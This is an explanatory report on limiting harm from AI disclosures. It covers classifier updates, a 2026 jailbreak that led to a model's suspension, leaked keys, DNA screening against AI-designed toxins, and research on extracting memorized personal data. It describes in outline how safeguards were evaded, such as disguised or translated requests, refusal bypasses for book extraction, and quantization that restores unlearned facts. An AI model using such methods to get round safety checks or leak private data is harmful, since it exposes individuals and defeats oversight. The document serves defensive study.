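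Later research has supported the case for frequent updates. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a widely used safety classifier that had not been updated since its training blocked 72% of harmful requests in plain language. When the researchers disguised the requests using three techniques new to the classifier, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe rapid response for a commercial classifier. Several of them work for Sangfor Technologies, which sells it. Sangfor's staff used to take between a few days and two weeks to deal with each new threat, and could handle only three or four a month. With an automated system that writes training examples, checks them and retrains the classifier, an update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. In the two months from April 2026, the system dealt with 14 of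 15 new threats without anyone taking over.

Those 16 to 24 hours do not include the time before anyone notices the threat. Sangfor learns about many new kinds of harmful request from customers, such as a bank that notices its chatbot helping people to gamble. The company also searches automatically for unfamiliar conversations, but human reviewers see a group of similar ones only after the search has found at least 30. By then the chatbot may have given dozens of harmful answers.

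### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a government order led Anthropic to withdraw a model three days after releasing it. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes most of these events. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It also released Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

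The two products differed mainly in their safeguards, so Fable 5's safety depended heavily on its classifiers. As a safety margin, Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who found a small gap would most likely gain access only to harmless material. The company also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and study jailbreaks.

Researchers at Amazon nevertheless got around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The United States government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order that required it to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

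Anthropic complied but objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It argued that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new models. The government evidently judged otherwise, but gave no details of its concern in its letter.

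Anthropic then examined the report with Amazon and the government. It found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration code. Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored public access on July 1.

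The company wrote that it expected people to find more jailbreaks even with the new classifier, and that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to them. It hoped that it and its partners would find the serious ones first. It invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks and began setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common severity scale, so that companies and governments could agree on which jailbreaks need an urgent response.

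A developer has no reason to repair a fault quickly if it does not accept that the fault exists. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed another jailbreak shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real one.

The withdrawal stopped the technique from producing anything new between June 12 and July 1, because the general public could not use the model. Anthropic could withdraw the model because it ran on systems Anthropic controlled. But the withdrawal could not remove the list of vulnerabilities or the demonstration code from the Amazon researchers, from officials who had seen them, or from anyone else who had used the same technique in the first three days. The stored customer data might have helped Anthropic identify those other users, but not recover what they had obtained.

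The model had probably disclosed little worth recalling. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other models could have given the same help. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion, although it specified which models it had tested. If Anthropic is right, the withdrawal prevented very little harm and left every customer without the model for more than two weeks. The episode shows that a company can shut down a model quickly and patch it within weeks, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so prevents most of the harm, because the disclosure was so mild.

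The new classifier introduced in the repair also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In August, Anthropic relaxed a different set of restrictions, under which Fable 5 had been passing many biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced this by about 85% in the company's tests. People who put prevention first point out that Anthropic could still loosen an overly strict safeguard two months after launch, whereas it could not recall information that the model had already disclosed.

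### How quickly anyone notices

Fast repair depends on someone noticing the fault, and that person is often a recipient. Suppose each recipient has the same independent chance p of reporting what happened. On average, 1/p people receive the information before the developer gets its first report. If one recipient in 1,000 reports it, that average is 1,000 people, whether the leak reaches 50 people a day and is reported after 20 days or reaches five a day and is reported after 200.

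Under this assumption, the developer can reduce the number of people affected by making reports more likely. If one recipient in 100 reports the fault, the average falls to 100 people, or two days. This is the practical argument for rewarding people who report faults and making reporting easy for ordinary users. Automatic monitoring can reduce the number further if it recognises a disclosure before anyone complains. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring alongside reports from employees, users, regulators and the press. A fault reported by a journalist may already have been public for some time.

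People are probably more likely to report some kinds of disclosure than others. The man at the clinic had no reason to hide what he saw, but someone who deliberately extracts dangerous instructions, or a thief who finds a way to read other people's records, has every reason to keep quiet. Peng and colleagues thought that monitoring would work best if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use techniques similar to those of malicious people. That was true of the Amazon researchers, but it may be less true when a jailbreak is worth a lot of money.

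### Whether the first disclosures are mild

A fast patch prevents most of the harm only if the harm starts small or builds up gradually. Peng and colleagues suggest two ways this might happen with dangerous requests. People may try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before anyone uses it for something serious. A serious project may also require a long series of answers, so a developer who notices the early ones can interrupt it.

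Fast repair does not protect a patient whose diagnosis has already leaked, though it can still protect other patients. The first record a chatbot shows to a stranger may be as sensitive as the thousandth, and one reply may be enough to reveal it completely.

### Whether the patch holds

The figure of 17,200 prevented disclosures is correct only if the patch blocks every later disclosure. If it blocks only some, the rest continue for the other 344 days of the year.

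| Share of later disclosures the patch blocks | People reached by day 21 | People reached afterwards | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,050 | 0 | 1,050 |
| 99% | 1,050 | 172 | 1,222 |
| 90% | 1,050 | 1,720 | 2,770 |
| 0% | 1,050 | 17,200 | 18,250 |

A patch that blocks 90% of later disclosures still prevents 15,480 of them, but more people receive the information after the repair than before it. In this example, that happens with any patch that misses more than about 6%. A developer may therefore do better to spend a few extra days on a thorough repair, especially if the developer can withdraw the faulty feature in the meantime.

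A repair is less reliable against deliberate attempts because people can try again. If a patch blocks 99% of attempts, and each attempt has an independent chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a good classifier may block all of them for the same reason. The company may also suspend the account long before the hundredth attempt. But a determined person may still get past a patch that blocks most attempts. Anthropic's draft severity scale also allows for jailbreaks that have no near-term remedy because they exploit a basic ability of the model.

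Accidental leaks are easier to close because ordinary patients won't look for another way in once the clinic's company corrects the permissions that let the chatbot read a stranger's record. A patch is therefore most likely to hold for the kind of disclosure that has already harmed its first victim the most.

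## The view that leaked information can be made useless

Supporters of prevention and supporters of fast repair focus on the AI system, while people who hold the third view focus on what someone can do with a leaked copy. They accept that some disclosures will happen and that copies will survive. They would make other kinds of information more like a stolen password that its owner has reset, by changing the locks, laws and supplies that make the information useful.

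### Adaptation and resilience

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the general version of the argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They trace harm from AI through five steps: someone develops a capability, it reaches users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, a first harmful event follows, and that event leads to wider damage. Refusal training, filters and staged release act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, with the first two taken as given.

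Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who tries to break into a company by using AI to write deceptive emails, each tailored to one employee. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which the researchers call avoidance. It can train employees to recognise such emails, which is defence. It can also keep some false documents among the real ones, so that a thief who gets in cannot be sure what the stolen files are worth. This is a remedy, because it reduces the damage after the break-in.

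Bernardi and colleagues argue that society needs such measures because safeguards on models will never be complete. Some developers release models without safeguards, and others publish model weights, which lets people remove the safeguards cheaply. Thieves may also steal weights that developers keep private. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper over time, so more people will be able to do it.

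In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also argue for defences that go beyond aligning models and limiting their spread, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience "the most neglected component" of these defences and say it must become central. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, offers resilience as an alternative to government limits on what companies can release, though it also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

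These programmes are for society as a whole, and none is mainly about leaked information. Computer security engineers have long applied the same idea to leaks. A contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, advises anyone who has accidentally published an access key to create a new one and deactivate the old one. In biosecurity, *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) adds disease monitoring, tracing attacks to their source and emergency response to the usual preventive measures.

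### A leaked access key

An access key is a string of characters that a program sends to an online service to prove that it may use an account. Suppose a clinic accidentally publishes the key to its cloud storage on a web page, a model memorizes it, and a coding assistant later reproduces it for a stranger. This could easily happen. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes the search that found these working keys and passwords in Common Crawl.

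The clinic can deal with the key in five steps:

1. It learns that the key has leaked.
2. It creates a new key.
3. It puts the new key into every program that used the old one.
4. It tells the storage service to refuse the old key.
5. It checks the service's records to see whether anyone used the old key in the meantime.

After the fourth step, every copy of the key is useless, because the service checks the key at each use and the clinic can change what the service accepts. This remains true even if the model keeps reproducing the old key for years. The clinic did not have to meet any of the three conditions for recall, which are identifying the holders, reaching them and verifying that they deleted the key. In the earlier model of holders, cancelling the key reduces q, the chance that any one holder can do harm with it, to zero for all of them at once.

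The clinic still has to act before someone uses the key. The SANS contributor deliberately posted keys for Amazon's cloud service on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and within minutes received alerts that someone was trying them. Nearly all the attempts came from one company, and it can be hard to tell whether someone trying a key is a researcher or a thief. In a similar test, described in *We leaked 75 AWS keys to see who watches private repos turn public*, GitHub automatically detected the exposed keys and reported them to Amazon, which removed their most dangerous permissions 4.5 to 9 hours after exposure. That is too slow to stop a program that tries a key within minutes.

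People are much slower to disable leaked keys. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys to 14 services. The keys had been publicly visible for 12 months on average. The researchers emailed the owners and then checked every day what they did. Within two weeks, the number of keys visible on the websites fell by half, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, and by 44% after almost six months.

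Many owners had therefore deleted the key from the page instead of cancelling it. Demir and colleagues warn that this does not make the key safe, because anyone can still find it in a cached or archived copy. Some owners may have thought that deletion was enough, while others may have had too many programs that depended on the key. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* reports that over 64% of the leaked credentials the company had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for dealing with such leaks, so it has an interest in alarming figures, but it plausibly explains that teams avoid changing keys because doing so might cause an outage.

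Even an organisation that specialises in security can be slow to cancel leaked credentials. In November 2025, a contractor for the United States Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) created a public GitHub page that came to hold passwords and keys to many of the agency's internal systems. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a computer security news site, reports that the page went offline soon after the news site and a security consultancy notified the agency in May 2026, but that the Amazon keys worked for another 48 hours. A week after the warning, it reports, the agency was still struggling to cancel the leaked credentials. CISA said it had no indication that the leak had compromised any sensitive data.

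The same page contained a detailed map of the agency's computer systems. *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported It Leaked* points out that changing the keys does not make the map useless to any attacker who saved it. The agency could make the map obsolete only by rebuilding the systems the map describes.

A key may also protect information that nobody can replace. In 2016, attackers used a key from public code to reach the private data of 57 million Uber users. Demir and colleagues found a working key to a school safety system that held assessments of which pupils might be a threat. The organisation cancelled the key after the researchers warned it, but that would not have helped the pupils if anyone had already copied the assessments.

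### A leaked diagnosis

The clinic whose chatbot showed a patient's diagnosis to a stranger can try the same steps. The stranger reported the disclosure, so the clinic learned of it at once and completed the first step faster than most key owners do, but it cannot complete the remaining steps.

Giving the patient a new record number would not help, because the man read her name, and the clinic cannot change her diagnosis. Even if she recovers, she may not want anyone to know that she was ill. The clinic also cannot cancel the information, because the man can use it without any service checking it first. If he tells her employer, the employer can believe him without checking. Nor can the clinic look up who has used the information, since conversations between neighbours are not logged.

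False documents, which Bernardi and colleagues suggest for a company's servers, would do more harm than good here. The clinic could make the man doubt what he read by spreading several conflicting diagnoses, but it would be lying about its own patient. If one of the false entries reached her medical record, a doctor might give her the wrong treatment.

Once the information is out, only the consequences can be limited. Discrimination law may forbid an employer from dismissing the patient because of an illness, and the clinic may owe her compensation. Courts and data protection law can sometimes restrict further publication or remove a page from search results. But she can use the law against a dismissal only if she finds out why it happened and can prove it, and the law can't help her if a friend stops inviting her to dinner.

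The diagnosis can be replaced where it serves as proof of identity. If her insurer accepts knowledge of it as proof over the telephone, someone could use it to impersonate her, and the insurer can prevent this by asking for different proof. A website that asks for a pet's name can do the same. Personal facts can be replaced when they serve as passwords, which is a good reason not to use them that way.

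A diagnosis can also come to matter less if people become less prejudiced about the illness or no longer depend on an employer for their medical care. This would be the fullest form of resilience, because it would protect even patients whose leaks are never discovered. But such changes may take decades, which is too late to help this patient, whose neighbour already knows the diagnosis.

### How other kinds of information compare

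Most leaked information falls between the key and the diagnosis. The times in this table are rough estimates, except for the figure on keys.

| Disclosed item | What neutralises it | How long that takes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password or access key | The owner replaces it and cancels the old one | Minutes for a simple account; owners in the study by Demir and colleagues had cancelled about 26% of working keys two weeks after the warnings | The owner, in staff time and possible outages |
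| Card number | The bank blocks the card and issues another | Minutes to block, usually days for the new card | Mostly the bank; the customer updates regular payments |
| Phone number | The person gets a new number | About a day for the number, much longer to tell every contact and service | The person |
| Home address | The person moves | Usually months | The person |
| Medical history | Nothing; the law can limit some consequences | No end date | The patient |
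| Face or genome | Nothing; services can stop accepting it as proof of identity | A lifetime, and longer for relatives who share much of the genome | The person and their family |
| Software flaw | The maker issues a fix and users install it | Until the slowest user installs it | The maker and its users |
| Trade secret | Nothing restores secrecy; courts can forbid some uses | Until the secret is out of date | The company that owned it |
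| Knowledge of a pathogen | Controls on materials, vaccines and prepared hospitals | Years, and never completely | Suppliers, laboratories and taxpayers |

Leaked information is easiest to neutralise when somebody issued it. A bank can replace a card number because the number works only while the bank accepts it. Faces and illnesses have no issuer who could replace them. A person can in principle change their home address, but moving house is a severe burden to bear for someone else's software fault, and it does not help if the new address leaks too.

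A trade secret loses value as competitors catch up, and a software flaw matters less as more people install the fix. But a genome remains informative, and may become more so as scientists learn to read more from it.

### A physical barrier behind dangerous biology

Nobody can make people forget what they know about a pathogen, but companies that make synthetic DNA can screen each order before filling it. This puts a check between the information and its use, much as a storage service checks a key before granting access. The same check applies whether the customer learned the sequence from an AI, a library or a colleague.

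Such a barrier can reduce the risk more than a large cut in the number of holders. In the earlier invented example, one person in 1,000 was both able and willing to do harm, and 1,050 holders produced a 65% chance that somebody would. Halving the number of holders reduces that chance to about 41%. A barrier that has a 90% chance of stopping each dangerous person, independently of the others, reduces it to about 10%, even if all 1,050 holders keep their copies. Real barriers are less reliable, because a gap that one person finds may be open to everyone else.

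In November 2026, the United States made DNA screening mandatory for much of its publicly funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains the rules in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the laboratory. New ones must generally block any job that approved software has not authorised.

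The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover buyers with only private funding. NTI observes that suppliers who serve only those buyers have little reason to pay for screening, and it wants Congress to extend the rules to the whole market. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, gives further objections from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University. She points out that many benchtop machines are already in use, that the policy applies only in the United States, and that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous pathogen. She would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparation, which help against natural epidemics too.

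The limit to one country may matter less than it seems. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell to American customers, even without a treaty.

The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio hopes that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If exactly 80% of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those caught a given dangerous order, a buyer who picked a supplier at random would still succeed 28% of the time, and one who knew which suppliers did not screen would succeed every time. For that reason, Monrad and colleagues also want policies to leave malicious buyers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

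### AI-designed toxins and the screening software

In October 2025, a Microsoft-led team published a study in *Science* that tested whether AI could defeat this barrier. The work began two years earlier, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing for a workshop on the safety of AI in protein design. They used AI to design altered versions of a known toxin on a computer and submitted their sequences to four DNA synthesis companies. Nearly all of the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

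The researchers then extended the test to thousands of altered versions of known toxins, which they ran against existing screening tools, according to Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* page. The results varied by tool and by toxin. eWeek's *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that, in the worst case, the software missed every altered version of one toxin. These were digital designs, and a sequence that passes screening will not necessarily produce a working poison. But the software was supposed to stop orders for such sequences without anyone having to make the protein and test whether it was toxic.

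The researchers kept the weakness confidential while they repaired it. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that before publishing anything, they alerted an international consortium of DNA suppliers and biosecurity experts in federal agencies, and helped write patches. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* says that the work took ten months and that DNA synthesis companies around the world received the result. Eric Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* says the software became much better at identifying sequences that suppliers should restrict.

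Horvitz (2026) later gave four patched tools a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two performed robustly without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other kinds of screening, because protein design tools keep improving.

The team also had to decide how much to publish. A White House biosecurity official who saw the early paper at the 2023 workshop advised against distributing it. The researchers eventually published their findings but restricted access to the sensitive details. Microsoft says the paper went through a modified form of peer review.

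This is the best evidence that people can reduce the danger of hazardous information without recalling it. It also supports those who put prevention first, because the repair came before publication. If a chatbot had explained the same weakness to a malicious stranger in 2023, that person could have tried to exploit it in the months before the software was repaired.

### Who pays and who has to know

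The company whose AI made the disclosure does not appear in the last column of the table. It pays for prevention and patches, but other people do most of the work of neutralising leaked information. A clinic that never used the coding assistant has to change its keys, and a woman who never spoke to the chatbot has to move house. The law may eventually make the company pay some of these costs, but the victim usually has to deal with the problem first.

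Defences against hazardous biology face a similar difficulty. NTI notes that responsible suppliers compete against firms that save money by skipping screening. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts whether NIST will receive enough money for the work the new policy assigns it. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as an addition to safeguards on models. An AI company that weakened its own defences because other people had theirs would be shifting the expense onto them.

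Replacement also depends on someone discovering the leak and telling the right person. The CISA credentials were public for almost six months before KrebsOnSecurity notified the agency. GitGuardian's system had automatically warned the owner of the page, who did not respond. When Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of exposed keys, 58% of the emails bounced.

Those leaks were on public pages, where outsiders can search for them. Only the user and the AI company can normally see a private conversation with a chatbot. If the chatbot gives someone a working key and that person keeps quiet, the key's owner has no reason to replace it. Many services issue keys in a recognisable format, so an AI company could search its systems' replies for them and alert the services that issued them. A diagnosis has no such format, and a program that found one could not easily determine whether the user was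 the patient.

Some defences work even if nobody notices the disclosure. A key that expires after an hour becomes useless even if its owner never learns that it leaked, and a DNA supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing where the customer found the sequence. But someone has to build these defences before the information leaks, and nothing comparable can be built for most private facts.

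## Does a fix remove memorized personal data or only hide it?

Fast repair helps only if the repaired system stops disclosing the information. The clinic can be fairly sure of this, because its chatbot took the diagnosis from connected records and the company could correct the permissions. But a memorized phone number is stored in the model's weights, which most patches change only slightly or not at all. If someone can still extract the number after the patch, the exposure window is still open, however quickly the developer acted.

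### How a model memorizes a phone number

During training, a model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. For most text, the model improves by learning general patterns such as grammar. No general pattern predicts the digits of a stranger's phone number, so the model can predict them well only by storing them. Each time the same passage recurs in the training data, the algorithm adjusts the weights again to make the same tokens more probable.

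*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test for memorization. Researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of known training text, and count the passage as extracted if the model produces the remaining 50 exactly. Fifty tokens are about 38 words, which is too many to match by luck.

The probability of the whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it:

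P(suffix) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

Suppose the software picks each token at random according to these probabilities. If the right token has a probability of 0.99 at every step, the model reproduces the suffix about 61% of the time. If that probability falls to 0.90, the rate drops to about 0.5%, although the right token is still by far the most likely at each step. At that rate, someone who tried 1,000 times would have a 99% chance of getting the whole suffix at least once. A small change to the weights can therefore make a model pass a privacy test most of the time while leaving nearly everything it memorized in place.

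Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce more training text when they are larger, when the text is repeated more often in the training data, or when the prompt includes more of the text that precedes it. Each tenfold increase in model size added about 19 percentage points to the share of tested passages that a model reproduced. The researchers deliberately included many heavily repeated passages, so the share for the training data as a whole would be much lower.

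Model size, meaning the number of weights, has a similar effect on personal data. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, took English web pages containing email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles. They gave each model the 200 tokens before the personal detail and checked whether it produced the detail exactly. Three of the seven models were trained on the collection containing these pages.

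| Model | Weights | Email addresses recovered, of 4,695 | Phone numbers recovered, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1.3 billion | 267 (5.7%) | 138 (4.6%) |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 2.7 billion | 442 (9.4%) | 256 (8.5%) |
| GPT-J 6B | 6 billion | 726 (15.5%) | 495 (16.5%) |

Nazare and colleagues conclude that Twitter handles leak most and phone numbers least, but they compare total leaks and tested three times as many handles as phone numbers. In English, phone numbers leaked most as a share of the items tested in five of the seven models.

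These tests are close to a worst case. A person who has the exact 200 tokens before a phone number has probably already seen the number on the page it came from. When Nazare and colleagues reworded the English text but kept its meaning, the models produced only about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses as with the original wording.

### What researchers have recovered from released models

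*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reported the first widely noticed extraction, from OpenAI's GPT-2. The researchers had the model generate large amounts of text, selected 1,800 samples that looked memorized, and confirmed that 604 were. Excluding news stories, 46 of these contained the names of individuals. Another 32 contained contact details, which in half of the cases belonged to private individuals. Some of the recovered passages had each appeared in only one training document.

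GPT-2 continued whatever text it received, while ChatGPT was trained further to hold a conversation and avoid harmful answers. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that this further training mostly hid memorized text, though it had seemed to prevent leaks. They recovered more than 10,000 different passages of ChatGPT's training data, each at least 50 tokens long, for about $200 in fees. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorized personal data.

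The researchers told OpenAI about the method 90 days before publishing it. They also distinguished an exploit, a particular method of extracting data, from the underlying vulnerability: the model memorized the data, and people can get it to depart from its conversational training. A company can easily block one exploit, for instance by filtering the requests it uses, but the data remains in the weights, where a very different exploit may still reach it.

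Ahmed and colleagues tested whether later safeguards had changed this. In August and September 2025, they tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright, from four models that companies offer to customers. They supplied a short opening from each book, and the model had to produce the rest. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The share recovered is the number of words in those passages divided by the number in the whole book. This table gives the results for the first Harry Potter novel.

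| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main run | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model and mostly reported their best single run, so the table is not a ranking of the companies' overall safety. Most of their other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, but they recovered nearly all of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As a check, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training and recovered none of it.

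GPT-4.1's low figure is partly due to refusals. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but the researchers recovered more text when they tested later chapters separately, so it had clearly memorized more of the books than the first test found. It also sometimes fulfilled a request that it had refused earlier.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on September 9, 2025. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. When the 90-day notice period ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models, and these percentages may be too high or too low for them.

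Copies and quotations of Harry Potter recur throughout the web, whereas a private phone number may appear on only one page. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how many people's private details a commercial chatbot could disclose. It is much better evidence about safeguards, because companies had strong legal reasons to stop their models from reproducing these books and did not fully succeed.

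### What filters and refusals leave in the model

A developer who learns that a model has memorized someone's phone number has five main options.

| Fix | What the developer changes | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Software that checks each answer | The number, unchanged in the weights |
| Refusal training | How the model responds to certain requests | Most or all of the link between the person and the number |
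| Unlearning | The weights, to make the number less likely | Often enough information to recover the number |
| Overwriting | The weights, to link the person to a false number | The false number, and possibly a trace of the true one |
| Retraining without the number | The training data and all of the weights | Copies on the web, in the old model and in other companies' models |

An output filter searches an answer for personal data, such as phone numbers and home addresses, and removes it before the user sees the answer. One version blocks anything formatted like a phone number, which also prevents a customer from getting a pharmacy's number. Another blocks only numbers whose owners have asked for protection. This blocks much less, but the company has to keep a list of those private numbers to recognise them.

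The filter works on the answer, so it can block a number whether the model memorized it, found it on a web page or made it up. But it can remove only what it recognizes. A Google filter sometimes replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers with a notice about reciting copyrighted text, yet Ahmed and colleagues still recovered three-quarters of the Harry Potter novel.

Whether refusal training works depends more on how someone asks. A developer may train a model to decline questions about private people using mostly English examples. To test whether other languages get around the safeguards, Nazare and colleagues translated their English passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German. Searches for a sample of 600 translations found no copies online, so the models had probably never seen the translated text. The models still produced many of the same personal details.

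The effect was strongest in the models with the most multilingual training. One of Meta's Llama models produced 91% as many Twitter handles from Italian text as from English. The highest figures among the multilingual models were 69% for email addresses and 29% for phone numbers. Among the models trained mainly on English, the highest figures were about 45% for Twitter handles, 17% for email addresses and 4% for phone numbers. Nazare and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity for a passage was usually closer to that for a faithful translation than to that for an English paraphrase. This suggests that the models link the personal detail to the content of a passage in a form that several languages share.

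Nazare and colleagues tested only small models, with at most 7 billion weights, and did not test commercial chatbots with filters. Their result is still a good reason to test a privacy patch in more than one language. They also cite earlier research on unlearning in which a fact deleted in English typically survived word for word in Spanish or Chinese.

### Whether unlearned facts come back

Unlearning is meant to go further than refusal by removing the information from the model. Many methods work roughly like training in reverse. The developer collects the unwanted text and adjusts the weights to make the model less likely to produce it, sometimes while training on other text to preserve the model's general abilities. Afterwards, the model usually stops giving the unwanted answer, but it may still contain the information and have lost only the usual way of retrieving it.

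Deeb and Roger (2025), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to test whether unlearning removes information or only hides it. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and then asked it about the rest, which could not be inferred from the retrained facts. If unlearning had removed the information, the model should still have been unable to recall the remaining facts.

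When a model was retrained after unlearning, it recovered 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning on facts from its original training. The retraining had not supplied those answers, so they must have survived in the weights.

Recovery can also happen without retraining. People often round a model's weights to fewer digits, a process called quantization, so that it will run on a cheaper computer. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2025) studied unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. On average, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after heavy rounding. Unlearning had probably changed many weights so little that they rounded to the same values as the original weights.

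An ordinary user of a hosted chatbot cannot round its weights or retrain it. If the model no longer gives out a phone number, even when the question is rephrased or translated, hiding the number may protect its owner almost as well as removing it. But some companies let paying customers train a private copy of a hosted model on their own data, which lets those customers use one of Deeb and Roger's methods. Someone who stole the weights could use all of those methods.

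### Replacing a true answer with a false one

Researchers at the University of Chicago have proposed a more precise repair called Whiteout. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* starts from the observation that a name and a birth date are each harmless alone, and only the link between them is private. Unlearning tries to make the true answer less likely directly, which can damage other information stored in the same weights. Whiteout instead trains the model to give a specific false answer, which makes the true one less likely as a side effect.

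To protect someone's home address, the developer would follow three steps:

1. Software combines an ordinary street name and house number with a real city, and checks that the address does not exist.
2. The model writes about ten varied sentences stating that the person lives there.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on those sentences in the usual way.

The second step uses the model's own writing so that the new sentences resemble its usual output and change little else in the model. The check in the first step prevents the model from directing a stalker to someone else's home.

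The Chicago team tested Whiteout on birth dates, email addresses and home addresses in six models with published weights and in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Before the repair, the models output the chosen details most of the time. Afterwards, none output the true answer to direct or indirect questions. The repair still worked when the team protected 500 people's birth dates in the same model, and scores for reasoning and safety hardly changed. On GPT-4o-mini, applying and checking one repair cost about $0.14.

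Other methods also stopped the leaks but did more damage to the model's abilities. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 3.2 scored 0.71 both before and after Whiteout. It scored 0.32 after one common form of unlearning and 0.02 after training to refuse, probably because that training made it refuse almost everything. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the other methods, because the team ran them without the extra training data that developers often use to preserve a model's abilities.

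The team then tried ten ways to recover the true details, including quantization, and all of them failed. One closely resembled Deeb and Roger's test. The team had protected five people, trained the model again on the true details of four, and asked about the fifth. The model didn't give the true answer.

This is the best evidence that a developer can do more than hide memorized data, even without retraining the model from scratch. The team also ran a statistical test for traces of training text in the model. It detected the true detail before the repair and only the false one afterwards.

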